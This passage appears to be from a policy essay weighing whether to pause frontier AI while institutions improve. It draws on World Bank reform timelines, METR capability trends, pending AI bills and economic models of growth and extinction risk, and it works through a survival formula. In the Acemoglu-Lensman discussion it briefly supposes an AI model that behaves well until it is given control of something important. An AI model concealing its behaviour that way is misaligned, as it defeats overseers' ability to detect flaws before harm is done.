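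But some of Fukuyama's obstacles are failures to make a deal, which coordination tools are supposed to help with. Suppose a new water system is worth $100 million to residents after they pay for it, and costs workers $30 million in lost wages and businesses $10 million in lost trade. The city could compensate both groups in full and leave residents $60 million better off. An AI mediator might find that deal sooner than a committee. But it couldn't convince the workers that the next mayor would keep paying them, and it wouldn't help against the armed gangs.

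Fukuyama also underrates how often officials don't know something. No one in Warren County could have read and compared a million votes without software. These tools have clearly helped governments learn, by showing a county what thousands of residents wanted and giving Scottish officials much the same analysis with less work. There is no good evidence yet that they have improved how governments decide, and none of the cases shows AI helping a government carry out a decision or reverse a bad one.

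Some of the missing links need no technology. Lukensmeyer suggests that when Congress asks for a citizens' assembly, its recommendations should go straight to a debate in the full House and Senate, so that no committee can quietly drop them. Members would have to explain in public why they agreed or disagreed. They would also have to give up some control over what Congress discusses, and Lukensmeyer admits it is unclear why they would want to.

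## Whether institutions could improve in time

People who lose from a reform usually resist it, as members of Congress might resist Lukensmeyer's. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* (2011) lists this among the reasons institutions change slowly. It estimates how long countries needed to get from roughly the condition of Haiti at that time to that of Ghana, a poor country with working institutions. Even the fastest took between 15 and 30 years. The estimates differ by aspect of government:

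| Aspect of government | At the pace of the 20 fastest reformers | At the pace of the fastest country to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the bureaucracy | 20 years | 12 years |
| Corruption (two measures) | 27 years on both | 14 and 16 years |
| Keeping the military out of politics | 17 years | 10 years |
| Government effectiveness | 36 years | 13 years |
| Rule of law | 41 years | 17 years |

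The World Bank adds that reform sped up considerably in the late twentieth century. It attributes this to citizens' demands for better government and to technologies that help supply it, which gives the tools-first position a little support.

The United States, China and the European Union start in better condition than Haiti, so they might improve faster. But rich countries can also take decades to make much smaller changes. The United States took 20 years to reform its rules for allocating donated kidneys, after critics asked whether they discriminated against the elderly and took enough account of medical urgency. The reform produced a single formula weighing ten factors, and it took as long as the 20 fastest reformers needed to build a competent bureaucracy.

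Governments can improve a single service sooner than they can improve as a whole. Mozambique raised the share of children completing primary school from 14% in 1999 to 46% in 2007. This suggests that a government might be able to build a competent AI regulator without first improving its other institutions.

### How fast AI is moving

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, also measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. Public models could complete tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of mostly software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

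The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

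A rule may apply to systems very different from those it was written for. If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, in eighteen months it would grow from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. Doubling the length of tasks does not make AI twice as dangerous, and a regulator doesn't have to double its staff each time to keep up.

### Laws and treaties so far

If the US Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act in early December 2026, most of its measures would have taken effect eighteen months later, in about June 2028, although the commerce secretary could have ordered emergency halts almost at once. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the act as the strongest of three serious proposals then before Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act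 would also put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

The European Union already has a law on AI but has postponed part of it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties on high-risk AI systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, more than six and a half years before the first of these duties will apply.

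International rules have taken longer still. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start work on rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Negotiators have not yet agreed on anything.

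Governments can move faster when one office can act alone. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The National Security Agency got a pause in code-breaking research within months, apparently just by asking. But executive orders and private requests are easier to withdraw than laws.

### Whether a crisis would speed up reform

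Supporters of a pause can reply that past timescales are misleading because reform speeds up after a disaster. The US Congress, for example, had considered a stronger drug law since 1933 without passing one. In the autumn of 1937, a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. By the following June, the United States had a law requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

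Congress could act quickly because it had a bill ready and an existing agency could enforce it. The cause of the deaths was also obvious. A disaster involving AI agents might be much harder to explain, and legislators could disagree for years about which rule would have prevented it.

The AI incidents of 2026 have so far had less effect in Congress. On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding safety standards in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition argued that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response. A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

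Hashim and colleagues are more hopeful, because politicians went from calling for action to publishing detailed bills within a few months. Those bills could be ready for use after a disaster, as the drug bill of 1933 was four years later. But bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. The strategy also relies on a crisis that is bad enough to change votes but mild enough for people to recover from.

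### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists have modeled whether delaying AI development is worthwhile. They reach different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about what happens when development stops.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. According to Markus Academy's (2023) notes on a talk by Jones, a planner chooses how intensively to use AI, which can be thought of as the number of years it is used. Each year of use makes everyone richer but adds to the chance that everyone dies. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the value of being alive at the resulting level of consumption.

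In one example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Suppose that life today is worth 6 units, and that its value rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. After *T* years of AI, life is worth 6 + 0.1*T*. One more year adds 0.1 units, but puts 1% of everything at risk. The planner stops when the two are equal:

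0.01 × (6 + 0.1*T*) = 0.1

This gives 40 years. By then consumption has grown about 55-fold, and the chance that AI has killed everyone is 33%.

The answer changes a lot if extra consumption loses its appeal faster. Economists describe how fast the appeal falls with a number, *γ*, which is 1 for the logarithm. At *γ* = 2, the value of life has a ceiling however much people consume, and the same calculation gives only four and a half years of AI and a 4% chance of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide in another model. When the equivalent number is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk however fast the economy grows.

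Jones's result therefore depends on how much people want to be richer. It also assumes that the danger ends when people stop using AI, and that waiting doesn't reduce the yearly risk. The model doesn't include institutions, so improving them can't justify a delay in it. An online extension, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added the option of a pause. The code behind the first results had stopped searching too early, and a correction in August 2025 found that a pause was best under some assumptions.

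### Slow adoption while people learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but may cause serious harm through misuse. They assume that nobody knows at first whether the danger is real, but that people learn more about it over time. If the harm appears, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one.

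Each year that a technology is used without trouble lowers the probability that it has a serious flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the flaw exists and, if it does, a 30% chance each year that it shows. After five years without trouble, the chance that it exists falls to about 4%. People who adopted the technology everywhere in the first year would have taken the full 20% risk, while those who started with a few industries would have had much less to undo if something had gone wrong.

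Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. They also find that a more rapidly improving technology can justify slower adoption when the harm is large and grows with productivity, because people then have more to lose if they can't reverse the adoption. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast if they don't pay for all the damage they cause.

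The argument holds only if the harm is irreversible in at least some industries. If everyone could switch back without loss, they could adopt the technology immediately and drop it at the first sign of trouble. The flaw must also become apparent while adoption is still limited. A model that behaves well until it is in charge of something important would be no safer after five years without incident. Because the argument is about adoption, it supports delaying the use of AI in power grids and courts more directly than it supports stopping research.

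### Why faster growth can lower the total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) object to the assumption that standing still is safe. If the world returned to the technology of 1924, they argue, the yearly danger might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through nuclear standoffs and dangerous biotechnology again. If the world went back often enough, one of the repeats would end in catastrophe.

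Suppose the world must pass through a stage of technology that carries a 1% risk each year. At the present pace, the stage lasts ten years and the total risk is about 10%. At twice the pace, it lasts five years and the total is about 5%. This is the familiar argument for leaving a state risk quickly.

Their second reason is that people give up more consumption for safety as they grow richer. A poor society accepts dangerous technologies because it badly needs what they produce. As it grows richer, it gains less from further consumption and has a more valuable future to protect, so it spends more on safety. The yearly danger therefore rises at first and later falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern in which pollution grows with early industry and then declines. In their basic model, long-term survival is possible only if *γ* is above 1, because otherwise the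 danger doesn't fall fast enough. A high *γ*, which makes Jones's planner abandon AI early, makes their planner spend more on safety.

The benefit of acceleration may be small. In one simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival from now on, and jumping ten years ahead raises this by about 0.7 percentage points.

The results are less clear when the danger comes from developing technologies rather than from having them. In the earlier example, suppose that doubling the pace also doubles the yearly danger, to 2%. Five years at 2% add up to the same 10%, so speed makes no difference. If doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous, because people test too many new things at once, the total rises to 20%. Advanced AI is probably closer to these two cases than to the earlier example, since hurried developers have less time to understand each model before they build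 the next.

Four assumptions carry most of the argument for acceleration:

- Technology eventually makes the world much safer. If it never does, catastrophe comes at any speed.
- All technologies speed up together. Advancing dangerous ones alone could raise the risk.
- Having a technology is the main source of danger, or developing it faster adds only moderately to the yearly risk.
- Governments respond sensibly as people become richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on this only for the part of their argument about wealth.

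Their own counterexample comes close to the institutions-first position. In it, technology makes the world more dangerous, while policies and protective tools improve with time at a pace that faster technology can't change. After *t* years, the protections divide the danger by (1 + *t*)². If the danger before protection grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total danger over all time stays finite. If faster technology makes it grow as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the yearly danger still falls, but so slowly that the total increases without limit, and a world that might have survived no longer can.

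*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a revised version published a year later, concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, takes this to mean that the paper "dismantles much of the contemporary obsession with technological pause". But it also quotes a passage in which rapid experimentation can make the safest rate finite. The model is an argument against permanent stagnation across the whole economy. Pausing frontier AI for a few years while vaccines and clean energy continue to improve is a different policy, and the third and fourth assumptions matter much more in judging it.

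### What a year of delay could buy

Gan (2026) studies a delay of that more limited kind in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A regulator wants to keep the monthly danger from AI below a ceiling without delaying any advance by more than a year. The one-year limit is based on an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

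In Gan's scenario, the last model developed is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows unless researchers make it safer. To meet the ceiling, they need to halve the danger almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months and the regulator allows 12 more, for a total of 30. Both promises can therefore hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

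Gan's main proposal is to do safety research first and then follow the original development schedule. This works because computing power keeps growing. After a year it has quadrupled, so a company can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use some of the rest for more safety research. In one version, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

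The percentages are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. But in the model, researchers reduce the danger, while a regulator only has to make companies give them the time and computing power. People often combine these two jobs when they talk about repairing institutions. The regulator needs inspectors who can tell safety research from other work, which is much less than a government needs to move from one row of the World Bank's table to the next. The regulator also has to be ready before the year of delay begins.

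### An illustration of waiting

None of these models includes institutions that improve at their own pace. A simple example with invented numbers can show how much that pace matters.

Let *b* be the yearly danger from everything else while the world waits (state risk), and *p* the chance that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe if it arrived today (transition risk). Better institutions reduce the second at a yearly rate *g*. If everyone waits *T* years, the probability of surviving both the wait and the transition is

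e^(−*bT*) × (1 − *p* × e^(−*gT*))

The first part falls with a longer wait and the second rises. Waiting pays at first only if

*g* × *p* / (1 − *p*) > *b*

If waiting isn't worthwhile at first, it never will be, because each year of reform removes less danger than the one before. When waiting is worthwhile, the best wait is (1/*g*) × ln(*p*(*g* + *b*)/*b*) years.

With *p* = 0.2, the rate of improvement must exceed four times the yearly danger. If that danger is 0.5%, institutions must reduce the transition risk by more than 2% a year, which means halving it within about 35 years. Some World Bank estimates of how long a whole reform takes are longer than that. The table compares four cases, each with an 80% chance of survival if nobody waits.

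| Case | *g* | *b* | Best wait | Survival with the best wait | Survival after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady reform | 0.05 | 0.005 | 16 years | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| Slow reform | 0.01 | 0.005 | None | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| AI tools speed up slow reform but double the other dangers | 0.05 | 0.01 | Under 4 years | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| Rapid work on AI risk alone | 0.5 | 0.005 | 6 years | 96.1% | 87.4% |

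In the first case, waiting 16 years raises the chance of survival by four percentage points. In the second, the same institutions improve too slowly, so every year of waiting makes things worse.

The third case tests the tools-first position. In it, AI tools make reform five times as fast, but the general models behind them also help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, which doubles the yearly danger to 1%. More than nine tenths of the possible gain disappears. If the danger rose above 1.25% a year, waiting would no longer be worthwhile. This result strengthens the case for tools that run on existing models.

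The last column matters most if rivals won't join a pause. A leader that can pause for only one year gains about half a percentage point from steady reform, and more than seven points if something cuts the transition risk by nearly 40% in that year, as a rate of 0.5 does. General reform of government has never worked that fast, but safety research and a narrow set of rules for AI developers conceivably could.

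Some of the formula's simplifications favour waiting. It leaves out the people who would die of curable diseases during the wait, whose deaths were Bostrom's reason for hurrying. It also assumes that other dangers stay constant. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that synthetic biology may eventually make it possible for anyone to cause an existential catastrophe, which would make the later years of a 16-year wait more dangerous than the first. However, the formula also leaves out the benefit of technical safety research done during a wait for better government. Including it would raise *g* and make waiting more attractive.

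### If institutions get worse

Institutions can also decline while people wait. Brookings' *Governance Matters 2010* (2010) reports that over a decade, nearly a third of countries changed significantly on at least one of six indicators of government quality, with roughly as many declines as improvements. On average, governance worldwide had not improved significantly in the previous dozen years.

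In the illustration, *g* is negative if institutions are declining. If the transition risk grows by 2% a year and the other dangers stay at 0.5% a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival from 80% to 72%. The chance falls both because the other dangers have ten more years to occur and because worse institutions are then in charge of the transition.

Nobody can know whether institutions will improve or decline. Suppose there is an even chance that they will improve at 5% a year or decline at the same rate. A fixed ten-year wait then gives a survival chance of about 84% if they improve and 64% if they decline, or 74% on average. That is worse than not waiting, and the chance of improvement would have to be roughly 82% for the two options to be equal.

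Waiting works much better if people can end the pause early. Suppose they review it after one year, end it if institutions have declined, and otherwise continue to the best date of about 16 years. If institutions decline, waiting then lowers survival by little more than one percentage point, and average survival across all cases rises to about 81%. This makes waiting slightly better than not waiting, instead of clearly worse, even though the uncertainty about institutions is the same.

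Reviewing the pause requires someone to detect the decline within a year and act on it. A year's change in the quality of government may be too small to measure, and officials have reasons to deny that their institutions are declining. Narrow tests of a regulator would be more useful than general indicators, since a government can repeat them every few months and compare the results.
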